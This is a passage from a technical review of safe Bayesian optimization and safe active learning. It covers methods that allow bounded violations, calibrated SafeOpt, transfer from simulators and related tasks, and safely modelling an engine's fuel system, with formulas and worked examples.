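Both kinds of method usually assume that a failed trial still yields a measurement of the constraint. A robot that falls over often yields none. Engineers commonly assign such trials an invented bad score, which takes expertise to choose well. Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, instead let the GP for the constraint learn from two kinds of observation. If $g$ is a quantity that must not exceed a limit $c$, they use

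$$p(y, \text{success} \mid g) \propto \mathbf{1}[g \le c]\;\mathcal{N}(y;\, g, \sigma_n^2), \qquad p(\text{crash} \mid g) \propto \mathbf{1}[g \ge c].$$

A successful trial gives a measured value $y$, while a crash shows only that $g$ was above the limit $c$, with every value above $c$ equally plausible. If $c$ is unknown, the model estimates it from the data, always above the highest value measured in a successful trial. Constrained expected improvement then picks the next setting.

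The test robot was a light four-legged machine learning to jump. High jumps need high motor currents, but too much current makes the control boards shut down in mid-jump. The method tuned four gains in 50 trials, 10 of which ended in crashes. The best setting, found in trial 26, was close to the settings that caused crashes. It gave a jump of 0.78 metres, compared with 0.65 metres from earlier manual tuning. The model estimated the current limit at 112 amperes, and the best jump used 104.

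SafeOpt would probably have had trouble here, because it must be given the limit before it starts. In a two-parameter simulation where it was given the limit, all of its trials were safe, but it never left its first region. In the crash method's case, 79 percent of trials were safe, and it could search the other regions. But it sets no cap on crashes, so it suits a robot that someone can pick up and restart any number of times.

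### A budget for total severity

Counting failures treats a temperature one degree above its limit like one that is fifty degrees above it. Xu, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *VABO*, give every violation a cost that depends on its size and limit the total. Let $v(x)$ be the amount by which setting $x$ breaks the limit, $c(v)$ the cost of that violation, and $b_t$ the budget left in round $t$. With one constraint, the algorithm picks the setting with the highest constrained expected improvement among those that satisfy

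$$\Pr\big(c(v(x)) \le s_t\, b_t\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the share of the remaining budget that one trial may use.

With the cost $c(v) = v^2$, a budget of 10 and $s_t = 1$, the first trial may exceed a temperature limit by up to 3.2 degrees. If it exceeds the limit by 2 degrees, that uses 4 of the budget, and the next trial may exceed the limit by at most $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$ degrees. Ten violations of 1 degree would use the whole budget, as would one of 3.2 degrees.

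If every trial stays within the remaining budget with probability at least $1-\epsilon_t$, the whole run is guaranteed to stay within the total budget with probability at least the product $\prod_t (1-\epsilon_t)$. For 20 trials and an overall probability of 90 percent, each $\epsilon_t$ has to be about 0.5 percent. These probabilities come from the GP, so a wrong kernel invalidates the guarantee, as it does for SafeOpt.

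Xu and colleagues tuned the valve position and two fan speeds of a simulated cooling system to save power. The refrigerant leaving the compressor had to stay below 331 kelvin, because hotter refrigerant breaks down the oil and increases wear. With a violation budget of 10, their method cut power consumption by about 9 percent in 20 steps. It was much faster than safe Bayesian optimization and slightly faster than constrained Bayesian optimization, whose violations totaled more than ten times the budget.

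Only part of this speed came from tolerating violations. With a budget of zero, the algorithm still found better settings sooner than safe Bayesian optimization did. Xu and colleagues suggest that their method enlarged the safe set only where this helped the optimization. GoOSE is also designed to do this, but it allows no violations. Raising the budget from 10 to 20 brought little further benefit.

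### A floor under cumulative reward

A company that experiments with its website can afford a bad day if its total income stays high enough. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, study this problem for a finite list of options, each with an unknown average reward. One option is the default, with average reward $\mu_0$. At every time $t$, the options chosen so far must satisfy

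$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{I_s} \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t,$$

where $I_s$ is the option chosen in round $s$ and $\alpha$ is the share of income that the company can afford to lose.

Conservative UCB first finds the option with the highest upper confidence limit. It then calculates a pessimistic total reward, using the lower confidence limits for all rounds so far and for this option. If the total stays above the floor, the algorithm tries the option. Otherwise it plays the default, which builds up a reserve.

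Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round and the company can lose 10 percent of that. Each round with the default adds $0.5 - 0.45 = 0.05$ to the reserve. An untried option might earn nothing, which would use up 0.45, so the algorithm plays the default nine times before its first experiment.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the floor holds at all times and the regret over $T$ rounds with $K$ alternatives is of order

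$$\sqrt{TKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ grows logarithmically. The first term is the usual regret without a floor, and the second is the price of the floor. Halving the permitted loss doubles that price, but it hardly grows with time, so its effect on average income fades. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid a price of this order, apart from the logarithmic factor. This is an unusually clear answer to what a safety requirement costs, and the theory of SafeOpt has no equivalent.

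The floor applies to average rewards, so bad luck can still push the rewards actually received below it. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the floor to the received rewards instead. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the floor to choices that depend on the situation, such as which customer is visiting.

A floor of this kind does little to protect any single round. After 1,000 rounds with the default, the reserve in the example is 50, enough for 111 consecutive rounds with no income.

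### Calibrating SafeOpt by its own errors

The limits on severity and reward assume that the confidence bounds are valid. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents SAFE-BOCP, an algorithm that limits the share of unsafe trials without this assumption. It uses online conformal prediction, which adjusts the width of prediction intervals after each observed error. SAFE-BOCP treats an unsafe trial as an error and adjusts SafeOpt's multiplier $\beta_t$.

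The simplest version assumes noise-free safety measurements. The user picks the number of trials $T$, the highest acceptable share of unsafe trials $\alpha$, and a step size $\eta$. The algorithm keeps a running score $\xi_t$, which starts below 1 and changes after every trial:

$$\xi_{t+1} = \xi_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha_0), \qquad \alpha_0 = \frac{1}{T-1}\left(\alpha T - 1 - \frac{1-\xi_1}{\eta}\right).$$

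Here $e_t$ is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe. The score sets the multiplier,

$$\beta_t = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1 + \mathrm{clip}(\xi_t)}{2}\right),$$

where clip replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The algorithm certifies a setting if the GP's lower limit with this multiplier is at or above the threshold, and it always keeps the seeds. At a score of 0 the multiplier is 0, so the predicted mean alone decides. At a score of 1 or more the multiplier is infinite, and only the seeds remain.

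This example uses $T = 21$, $\alpha = 0.2$, $\eta = 2$ and $\xi_1 = 0.6$. These values give $\alpha_0 = 0.15$, so a safe trial lowers the score by 0.3 and an unsafe one raises it by 1.7. The last column uses the GP from the one-gain example at the beginning, with gain 1 as the seed, and does not update it with data from later trials.

| Trial | Score $\xi_t$ | Multiplier $\beta_t$ | Result | Certified among gains 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 |
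|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.84 | safe | 1, 1.5, 2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.39 | safe | 1, 1.5, 2 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0 | unsafe | all four |
| 4 | 1.7 | infinite | safe | 1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | infinite | safe | 1 |
| 6 | 1.1 | infinite | safe | 1 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 1.28 | | 1, 1.5 |

After two safe trials, the algorithm accepts enough risk to try gain 3, which has a 43 percent chance of being unsafe under the model. Because that trial fails, the algorithm can try only the seed for the next three trials.

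### Why the kernel does not matter

The proof only counts errors. When the score is 1 or more, the algorithm runs a seed, which is safe, so the score falls. The score can therefore rise only from a value below 1, and one failure adds $\eta(1-\alpha_0)$, which gives

$$\xi_{T+1} < 1 + \eta(1-\alpha_0).$$

If the run contains $N$ unsafe trials, adding up all the updates gives $\xi_{T+1} = \xi_1 + \eta(N - \alpha_0 T)$. Combining the two,

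$$N \ <\ \alpha_0(T-1) + 1 + \frac{1-\xi_1}{\eta} \ =\ \alpha T.$$

In the example, $N$ is below 4.2, so at most four of the 21 trials can be unsafe. This bound does not depend on the kernel, the norm or the Lipschitz constant. A bad model leads to more failures early on, and the algorithm responds by using more of its trials on the seeds.

The result requires that the seed actually be safe and that $\alpha_0$ not be negative. Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for any target above zero, but the second condition means that $\alpha T$ must exceed 1. For example, a target of 5 percent is too strict for 20 trials.

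The limit also applies only to the run as a whole. In the example, one of the first three trials fails, a rate of 33 percent. Failures can also come in clusters. A long series of safe trials pushes the score far below zero, and the multiplier then stays at 0 until several failures have brought the score back up. The algorithm therefore tends to take more risk whenever it is under its limit, even if the user would have been happy with no failures. The limit also doesn't cover the recommended setting, which the algorithm may never have tried. A careful user would recommend only a setting that was safe when tried.

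### When safety measurements are noisy

Noise can make an unsafe setting look safe, so the algorithm would miss some unsafe trials. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a trial as unsafe unless its measurement exceeds the threshold by at least a margin $\omega$. They choose $\omega$ so that noise exceeds it with probability at most $1-(1-\delta)^{1/T}$ in each trial. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm then counts every truly unsafe trial, and the true share of unsafe trials is at most $\alpha$.

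For 25 trials, $\delta = 0.1$ and normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the margin is 0.26. The seed's true value therefore needs to be well above the threshold. If it is only 0.1 above, most trials there will count as errors, and the search may never move away from the seed.

The user also has to know how often large noise occurs. Zhang and colleagues show how to estimate this from recorded noise samples, but the tail probability in this example is only 0.4 percent, so their formula requires about 85,000 samples to bound it with 95 percent confidence.

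### How the calibrated version performed

In a one-parameter test with noise-free safety measurements, SafeOpt and SAFE-BOCP both used a length scale three times too long. SafeOpt's share of unsafe trials was above 30 percent for a considerable part of the run. SAFE-BOCP, with a target of 30 percent, stayed below it throughout and reached 97.5 percent of the best possible value by trial 20, while SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5 percent.

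With the correct kernel and a valid norm bound, SafeOpt had no unsafe trials and reached about 83 percent of the optimum in 20 trials. SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5 percent with a target violation rate of 10 percent. Tolerating violations thus improved performance very little when SafeOpt's assumptions held. The main benefit of calibration was protection against a wrong model.

SAFE-BOCP also met its targets in the film test that SafeOpt had failed. In a simulated chemical reactor with noisy measurements, SAFE-BOCP met its target at every noise level, while SafeOpt did so only when strong noise widened its confidence intervals.

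### Safety compared with a treatment nobody gave

In medicine, safety often requires that a new treatment not be much worse than the standard of care. A patient who receives the new treatment doesn't receive the standard one, so nobody observes how the standard treatment would have worked for that patient. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, published in July 2026, adapts the calibrated SafeOpt to this case.

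Let $Y(x_t)$ be the patient's outcome, with higher values better, and $\omega$ the shortfall that the user accepts. The algorithm counts a trial as safe if

$$Y(x_t) - \hat U_t + \omega \ge 0,$$

where $\hat U_t$ is an upper limit on the outcome that the same patient would have had under standard care. To find it, the researchers train a predictor on one part of the data from earlier patients and record its errors on another part. They then add a high percentile of these errors to the prediction for the new patient. If earlier and new patients are comparable, the true outcome exceeds $\hat U_t$ with probability at most $\epsilon$.

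Suppose a new drug lowers a patient's blood pressure by 12 units. The predictor estimates that the standard drug would have lowered it by 10, and 99 percent of its errors are below 5, so $\hat U_t = 15$. If the accepted shortfall is 4, the trial counts as safe because $12 - 15 + 4 = 1$ is positive. If it is 2, the result is $-1$ and the trial counts as a violation, although the new drug probably worked better than the standard one.

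Since $\hat U_t$ is sometimes too low, the algorithm aims for a stricter target,

$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha - \epsilon}{1 - \epsilon}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is 9.1 percent. The adjustment covers missed violations on average, but in a single run $\hat U_t$ may be too low more often than expected, so the firm cap on failures becomes probabilistic. The target also falls quickly as more quantities are estimated. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and four estimated quantities, each with $\epsilon = 0.01$, it is about 1 percent.

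In tests with the reactor simulator and film ratings, the algorithm kept violations below the permitted rate, and most of the violations it counted were false alarms. Ordinary Bayesian optimization far exceeded that rate. Accepting a larger shortfall led to better results and fewer returns to standard care. A poor predictor made the algorithm more cautious but not less safe. The guarantee failed when new cases differed from earlier ones, as they might when a trial moves to a hospital with older patients, and nobody corrected for the difference. The correction gives more weight to earlier patients who resemble the new ones.

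### Which harm suits which limit

All these methods learn from their failures, so the machine has to survive them. A 5 percent limit on violations over 100 trials is meaningless if the first failure destroys the machine. Conformal calibration can't prevent that failure, since the first trial depends on a multiplier that the user picked in advance. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* warns that controlling the rate of violations is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medical ones.

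If a strict guarantee's assumptions are false, it may be no better than a guarantee that allows some violations. SafeOpt doesn't widen its intervals after a failure, so with a badly wrong kernel it may fail more often than a calibrated search. But the calibrated search isn't safer in general. It may have an unsafe trial in every run and still meet its target, whereas most of SafeOpt's runs in the tests by Fiedler and colleagues had none, even with a heuristic multiplier.

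A failure budget fits failures that are separate and about equally serious, such as broken drill bits or a robot that someone has to put back on its feet. A severity budget fits damage that builds up, such as wear from overheating. A severity budget can also protect a part that breaks at a known point, if the cost function jumps above the whole budget there, but that protection depends on how accurate the GP is.

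A lower limit on cumulative reward makes sense when the reward is money, because a good week makes up for a bad one. It suits a clinical study poorly, because one patient's recovery doesn't compensate another for an injury. A limit on the rate of failures suits frequent, minor harms with quick and reliable feedback, such as recommending a film the viewer dislikes or making a batch of a product that inspectors discard.

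Strict safety remains the right aim when harm is irreversible, preferably with protection that doesn't depend on the model. Many machines need both strict limits and limits that allow some violations. A cooling system can run a few degrees too hot for an hour, which counts against a severity budget, while a separate pressure switch shuts it down before a pipe bursts.

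## Can simulators, related tasks or learned priors make the search faster without making it unsafe?

An engineer who tunes a new machine often has data from a simulator or a similar machine. These data can narrow the confidence intervals at settings untried on the new machine, so a safe search can certify those settings as safe sooner. But SafeOpt's safety proof requires the intervals to contain the true function. If the new machine differs from the data's source more than the model allows for, the intervals will be narrow around wrong values, and the algorithm may certify unsafe settings.

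According to Stenger and colleagues, a model of the system can supply a starting setting or a constraint such as a stability margin, and a fast but inaccurate simulator can become part of the GP. Including the simulator in the GP offers the most benefit, because its data then affect the prediction at every setting. It is also the riskiest use if the same GP is used to judge which settings are safe.

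Whatever other sources the search uses, safety depends only on the real system's constraint. *Constrained Bayesian Optimisation with Multiple Information Sources* (2026) defines feasibility by the target system alone, because predictions of a constraint may vary between sources. Its method does, however, allow violations during the search.

### The multi-task Gaussian process

A multi-task GP models the source and the target together. Each measurement carries a label $t$ for the task it came from, and the kernel becomes

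$$k\big((x,t),(x',t')\big) = \Sigma_{t,t'}\,k(x,x').$$

The task covariance $\Sigma$ is a small table showing how strongly the tasks are related. For two tasks with variance 1, its only unknown is the correlation $\rho$. Simulator runs enter the GP formulas as extra measurements with their own label. These runs can use any settings in the range, including ones that would wreck the real machine.

Suppose the simulator gives an exact score $s$ at some setting, and there are no real trials nearby. The predicted score on the machine then has mean $\rho s$ and variance $1-\rho^2$. This variance is 0.19 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.75 for a correlation of 0.5, compared with 1 without the simulator. Further exact simulator runs at other settings don't reduce it. With a threshold of 0 and a multiplier of 2, the simulator alone can certify a setting only if

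$$s \ \ge\ \frac{2\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{\rho}.$$

To certify a setting as safe without real trials, the simulated score must be at least 0.97 if the simulator's correlation with the real system is 0.9, and at least 3.46 if the correlation is 0.5. A weakly correlated simulator will almost never produce a score that high, so it can certify very little on its own.

The search can also combine real and simulated data. In the one-gain example from the beginning, a real trial at gain 1 scored 1.5, which was not enough to certify gain 2. The table adds an exact simulator score of 1.0 at gain 2.

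| Data used for gain 2 | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation | Lower limit, $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real trial only | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.82 | −0.80 |
| With simulator, correlation 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.54 | 0.74 | −0.44 |
| With simulator, correlation 0.9 | 1.04 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

The predicted mean is the same for both correlations, but the algorithm certifies gain 2 only with the higher one. If the user enters 0.9 when the true correlation is 0.5, the algorithm calculates a risk of 0.6 percent and tries gain 2, but the risk under the correct model is 8 percent.

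Estimating the correlation takes more data than a safe search has at the start. If ten independent pairs of measurements show a correlation of 0.5, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true value runs from −0.19 to 0.86. The first real trials are usually fewer than ten and close to the seed, so an estimate based on them is even less certain.

### Allowing for an unknown correlation

*Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler, 2023) widens the confidence intervals to account for uncertainty about the correlations between tasks. Its algorithm, SaMSBO, starts with a prior over these correlations. In each round it samples from the posterior and finds a range of correlations that contains a share $1-\delta$ of the posterior probability. It then scales the intervals by a factor $\gamma$, chosen to make them wide enough for every correlation in that range.

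Suppose the range is 0.5 to 0.9. If the GP uses 0.9, the factor is 2.24. If it uses 0.5, its intervals are already wider, and a factor of 1.13 is enough. In both cases the lower limit at gain 2 falls below the threshold, so the algorithm can no longer certify that gain as safe.

The correlation affects the predicted mean too, so the proved multiplier has a second term:

$$\bar\beta = \gamma\,\max_\Sigma \beta(\Sigma) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{2\,\|\mathbf{y}\|}{\sigma_n}.$$

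Here $\beta(\Sigma)$ is the multiplier that would be valid if the correlations $\Sigma$ were known, $\|\mathbf{y}\|$ is the square root of the sum of all squared measurements, and $\lambda$ is a factor of at least 1. (The paper writes $\beta^{1/2}$ for the multiplier.) With this multiplier, the intervals hold at all settings with probability at least $(1-\delta)(1-\delta')$, where $\delta'$ is the failure probability for known correlations.

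The theorem assumes that the functions are draws from a multi-task GP whose other parameters are known, and that the true correlation comes from the chosen prior. The model also applies one correlation to the whole range of settings. A simulator that is accurate at low gains but omits motor saturation at high gains would violate this assumption, and the error would occur at the high gains, where the machine is least safe.

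The second term also makes the proved multiplier too large to use. With 16 measurements of about 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, this term adds at least 80. In their simulations, Lübsen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0 to avoid overly cautious bounds, arguing that the theorem covers all tasks when only the real one has to be safe. They also fixed the underlying multiplier at 2. The simulations therefore test the algorithm with a heuristic multiplier, which most implementations of SafeOpt also use.

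The test system was a simulated version of the laser synchronization at the European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg. SaMSBO tuned the controllers of a chain of lasers, and for each trial on the main system it made 15 evaluations of two distorted copies. It needed more trials on the main system when the copies were more distorted, but it found the optimum at every distortion level tested. With five lasers and distortions of up to 10 percent, it found better settings in fewer trials than two safe methods that used no simulator.

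The results report the best value found but not the number of unsafe trials. The copies used the same laser model as the main system and differed only in how they modelled disturbances such as vibration. The experiment therefore tests a simulator that is imperfect, as simulators usually are, but not one that is wrong about which settings are unsafe.

### Certifying a region the seed cannot reach

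Data from elsewhere can also certify settings on the far side of an unsafe gap, without the interruptible trials that GoSafe needs. Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, first prove how far a search without such data can get. Let $\delta$ now be the largest kernel value between a setting $x$ and any of the $N$ settings tried so far. For a kernel with variance 1 and measurements scaled to a typical size of 1, the GP's probability that $x$ is safe satisfies

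$$\Pr\big(g(x) \ge h\big) \ \le\ \Phi\!\left(\frac{N\delta/\sigma_n^2 - h}{\sqrt{1 - N\delta^2/\sigma_n^2}}\right).$$

With common kernels, $\delta$ shrinks towards zero with distance, so the bound is close to the prior probability far from all trials. The paper's one-parameter example has 10 measurements, a noise variance of 0.01 and a fitted length scale of 0.126. With a multiplier of 2, the GP cannot certify any point more than 0.56 from the nearest trial. The second safe region is more than 0.7 away, so the search never reaches it.

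Data from a related task can supply the missing information. The main method of Li and colleagues models the target's safety function as the source's function plus a difference, each with its own kernel. Where the source data show a large safety margin and the GP predicts a small difference, the lower limit on the target's safety function can exceed the threshold even if the target has not been tested at nearby settings.

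They tested this on learning an unknown function safely, where each trial uses the most uncertain setting among those certified as safe. The certification rule is the same as in the robotics version of SafeOpt, so the result also applies to optimization. The table gives the average number of separate safe regions in which each method ran at least one trial.

| Method | Random functions, one parameter | Random functions, two parameters | Branin function |
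|---|---|---|---|
| With source data | 1.79 | 2.77 | 2 |
| Target data only | 1 | 1.29 | 1 |
| Learned prior | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1 |

The choice of test functions favoured transfer, because Li and colleagues kept only targets with at least two separate safe regions, each with a safe counterpart in the source data. The table therefore shows that, with transfer, the search can get from one safe region to another when the source data are right about the second region, but it does not show what happens when a region is safe in the source and unsafe in the target.

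The closest thing to such a failure came from a data set of measurements from two related engines. The model had 13 inputs and 500 measurements from the first engine, and the search had to respect a temperature limit on the second. A more flexible multi-task GP, which has more parameters to fit, was at first overconfident about safety and wrongly certified more settings as safe than the other models did. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and the errors declined only after they refitted the model at the hundredth trial. On a real engine, the trials before that refit would have been dangerous. The simpler model, which treats the second engine as the first plus a difference, did not have this problem and covered the safe region in far fewer trials than a search without data from the first engine.

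The simpler model has a different weakness, which is that it always includes the source function at full strength. If the source has variance 1 and the difference has variance 0.23, the two tasks have a correlation of 0.9. Lowering the correlation to 0.5 requires a difference with variance 3, which raises the target's total variance to 4. The model therefore cannot represent a target that varies as much as the source but is only weakly correlated with it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of kernel may perform poorly when the tasks are unrelated, while a kernel that includes the ordinary single-task GP as a special case can fall back on that GP.

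The transfer has no safety theorem. Its safety depends on the joint GP being right about the target, and the method uses a fixed multiplier of 2.

Large amounts of source data also slow the computation, because the time needed to fit a GP grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Li and colleagues fit the source part once and store the result. On the engine data, this cut the time for the last fit from 503 seconds to 19, compared with 10 seconds without source data.

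### Learning the prior from earlier tasks

The learned prior in the table comes from *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022). According to Li and colleagues, the method uses earlier tasks to learn the GP's parameters before the first trial and keeps them fixed during the search. It does not add old measurements to the new machine's data. Learning the parameters from other tasks addresses the problem, described earlier, of choosing a kernel without data from the machine.

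Engineers can use data from earlier tasks to test a prior before using it on a real machine. They condition the GP on a few measurements from an old machine and check whether its intervals contain the remaining measurements. The prior is calibrated if they do so as often as the confidence level specifies. The most useful calibrated prior is the sharpest, meaning the one with the narrowest intervals.

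The number of earlier machines limits how much such a test can show. If the intervals held on all of 20 machines, the failure rate on similar machines could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The new machine must also resemble the old ones, as if drawn from the same population. A prior learned from machines with smooth behaviour could be badly overconfident on one with a sharp resonance.

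In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the learned prior rarely led the search into a second safe region, which surprised them. They suggest this happened because they used only one source task, while a method of this kind normally needs several to separate what the tasks share from what is particular to each. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the method performs with data from several tasks, which it was designed for.

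### Antennas that share data

*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* applies transfer to mobile networks, where a single trial of an antenna setting may take a day. Its algorithm, CoSBO, tunes a new antenna using data from the most similar of several other antennas. The new antenna has no data on the parameter to be tuned, such as tilt, so CoSBO compares the antennas on another parameter, such as beam width. It then adds ten points from the chosen antenna's GP for tilt to the new antenna's GP and runs the version of SafeOpt that handles several constraints.

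CoSBO gives borrowed data less weight by attaching the measured correlation to them as a context, while the antenna's own data have context 1. The kernel is a squared exponential with length scale 1. If this length scale also applies to the context, the discount is small. The GP would then use a correlation of $e^{-0.85^2/2} \approx 0.70$ for an antenna whose measured correlation is 0.15, and 0.61 for one with no correlation.

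The tests used 15 simulated networks with 10 starting points each. With the most similar antenna as a source, CoSBO found the best tilt about seven trials sooner than the search without borrowed data, which would save a week on a live network. The gain was smaller for beam width. In one run, the borrowed data created three separate safe regions, and CoSBO explored all of them.

With data from the least similar antennas, whose correlations averaged 0.39 for beam width and 0.15 for tilt, CoSBO was about as fast as the search without borrowed data. A poor source therefore need not slow the search, but the comparison covers only the best value found, not the number of unsafe trials. Borrowed data could make an unsafe setting look safe without slowing the search. The paper describes CoSBO as keeping formal safety guarantees but gives no proof that covers the borrowed data. It proposes a minimum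 correlation for sources as a future safeguard.

### Using outside data only to steer the search

A user who doubts a simulator or other source can keep its data out of the safety model and use them only to choose among settings certified as safe. GoOSE and LoSBO both allow this because their safety does not depend on the model that predicts performance. If GoOSE's model overestimates performance at a distant target, a simulator that predicts poor performance there can help avoid the trials needed to reach it. If the simulator is wrong, the search takes longer but is no less safe.

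The drawback is that the search cannot certify points any sooner or cross a gap between safe regions. If a simulator predicts a better region on the far side, somebody still has to run the first trial there on the real machine. GoSafe can supervise that trial if the machine allows interruptions, and a successful trial provides a second seed. On other machines, the safety of the first trial depends on how well the simulator matches the machine in a region where nobody has compared them.

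## How can a system's model be learned safely when there is nothing to optimize?

Engineers often need an accurate model of a machine before they decide what to optimize. Engine developers, for example, use models to replace some prototype vehicles, tune controllers and stand in for missing sensors, as Schillinger (2019) explains in *Safe and Dynamic Design of Experiments*. The data come from a vehicle or a test bench, where a bad combination of inputs can damage the engine. Safe active learning chooses measurements one at a time, aiming to improve the model most while keeping the machine within its limits.

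No setting is better than another here, so regret has no meaning. Success can be measured by the prediction error at safe settings that were not in the training data, and by coverage, the share of truly safe settings that the model classifies as safe. Both matter, because a search that stays close to its seed may produce an excellent model of only a very small region.

### Uncertainty as the objective, safety as the constraint

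Schreiter and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, use two GPs. The first models the system's output $f$, and the second models a safety function $g$ that is at least 0 at safe settings. The next trial is the setting where the first model is least certain, among those that the second model considers safe enough:

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_{x}\ \sigma_f^2(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(g(x) \ge 0\big) \ge p.$$

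The GP's prediction is normally distributed, so the constraint is the same as

$$\mu_g(x) - \nu\,\sigma_g(x) \ge 0, \qquad \nu = \Phi^{-1}(p).$$

A required probability $p$ of 99 percent gives $\nu = 2.33$. At 50 percent, $\nu$ is 0 and the safety check uses only the predicted mean. *Safe Active Learning for Gaussian Differential Equations* (2024) suggests setting $p$ according to the consequences of a violation, lower if it only causes a delay and higher if it damages the system.

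The robotics version of SafeOpt certifies settings in the same way, with $\beta$ in place of $\nu$, but chooses among them differently. This method always tries the most uncertain certified setting. Berkenkamp and colleagues rejected that rule because it learns the entire function, which is the goal here. Unlike StageOpt's first stage or information-theoretic exploration, the rule does not separately reward extending the safe set. The set usually grows anyway, because both models tend to be uncertain near its edge.

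Schreiter and colleagues built the safety model as a classifier that can learn from both measured values and labels of "safe" or "unsafe". Labels are useful when a violation leaves no measurement, but they carry little information. An unsafe label adds no data to the system's model, so the most uncertain setting does not change, and the label shifts the predicted safety boundary only slightly. In an artificial example, Schillinger's algorithm therefore tried five unsafe settings close together before it found a safe one.

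### Two goals, two different trials

The table describes five settings of a machine under a single pair of models. The required probability of safety is 99 percent.

| Setting | Predicted output | Standard deviation | Probability of being safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | above 99.9% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 99.6% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 84% |

Setting 5 fails the safety test. Among the other four, safe active learning tries setting 1, which has the largest standard deviation. An optimizer that maximizes output, such as GP-UCB with a multiplier of 2, tries setting 4, whose upper limit is 2.8. Setting 1 cannot have the highest output within these limits, because its upper limit is 1.3 and setting 3 already guarantees 1.4.

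Suppose a trial reduces the standard deviation at the tried setting to 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged. The expected root-mean-square error over the four permitted settings falls from 0.40 to 0.27 after a trial at setting 1, but only to 0.35 after a trial at setting 4.

### The probability of failure over a whole run

Schreiter and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability of failure. Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2024), in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, give a limit of this kind that covers single settings as a special case. Let $\delta$ be the acceptable probability that a run of $N$ trials includes any unsafe one. If each trial has a risk of at most $\alpha = \delta/N$, then

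$$\Pr(\text{any unsafe trial}) \ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Pr(\text{trial } i \text{ is unsafe}) \ \le\ N\alpha = \delta.$$

For 25 trials and $\delta = 0.05$, each trial must be safe with 99.8 percent probability, so $\nu = 2.88$. With the more common level of 99 percent per trial, the formula only limits the risk of any unsafe trial during the run to 25 percent.

This multiplier is far smaller than the ones in SafeOpt's theorem because the guarantee is weaker. It covers only the settings tried, and the user must fix $N$ in advance. The guarantee doesn't need a norm bound or a Lipschitz constant, but it assumes that the initial safe data are enough to make the safety GP's uncertainty estimates correct.

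If the safety function really is a draw from the GP, the algorithm can pick its trials deliberately without harm, because it bases its choices on past data that the calculated probability already takes into account. On a real machine the model is only roughly right, and a rule that seeks out uncertain settings will often choose those where the model is wrong. *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2024) warns that its safety level of 97.7 percent applies to a setting drawn at random, and that deliberately chosen settings may be riskier.

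### Measuring a fuel system

Schillinger, Ortelt and colleagues, in *Safe Active Learning of a High Pressure Fuel Supply System*, applied the method to a petrol engine, in which a pump pushes fuel into a rail that feeds the injectors. The inputs were engine speed and the volume pumped per stroke. The output was the rail pressure, which also had to stay below a limit of 25 megapascals. The safety function was 1 minus the pressure divided by the limit, so 20 megapascals gave a value of 0.2. An engine cannot change speed instantly, so the program returned to a known safe setting after each measurement and checked several points on the way to the next.

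The original method assumes that the user knows the kernel's parameters. A length scale estimated from a few measurements is often too long, which makes the model treat distant settings as safe. Schillinger and colleagues compared two remedies in simulation. One was to fit the parameters to some initial trials in a region that experts knew to be safe, and the other was to fit them during the run while capping the safety model's length scale. The cap was a quarter of the input range up to the tenth trial and half of it up to the twentieth. The table gives averages over ten runs of 25 trials, including the initial ones. The error is a percentage of the mean pressure.

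| Initial trials | Unsafe trials | Coverage | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.7 | 78.5% | 4.51% |
| 12 | 1.2 | 99.3% | 0.29% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 97.9% | 1.03% |
| None, with capped length scale | 0.8 | 99.4% | 0.30% |

Using 20 initial trials left only five for exploring the rest of the range, but with only five initial trials, the estimated parameters were so poor that most later trials were unsafe.

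The required probability of safety was 99 percent, which allows an average of at most 0.25 unsafe trials in 25. The capped version had about three times as many, so the safety model overestimated the probability of safety. It did so even though the simulator was a GP fitted to engine data, which is the kind of function the method assumes.

In two runs on a real car with a 1.4-litre engine, the capped version averaged 0.5 unsafe trials, all close to the limit. Coverage reached 93 percent. The root-mean-square error was 0.70, about 18 times the error in the simulation. A plan that spread 25 measurements evenly and ignored the pressure limit had an error of 0.62.

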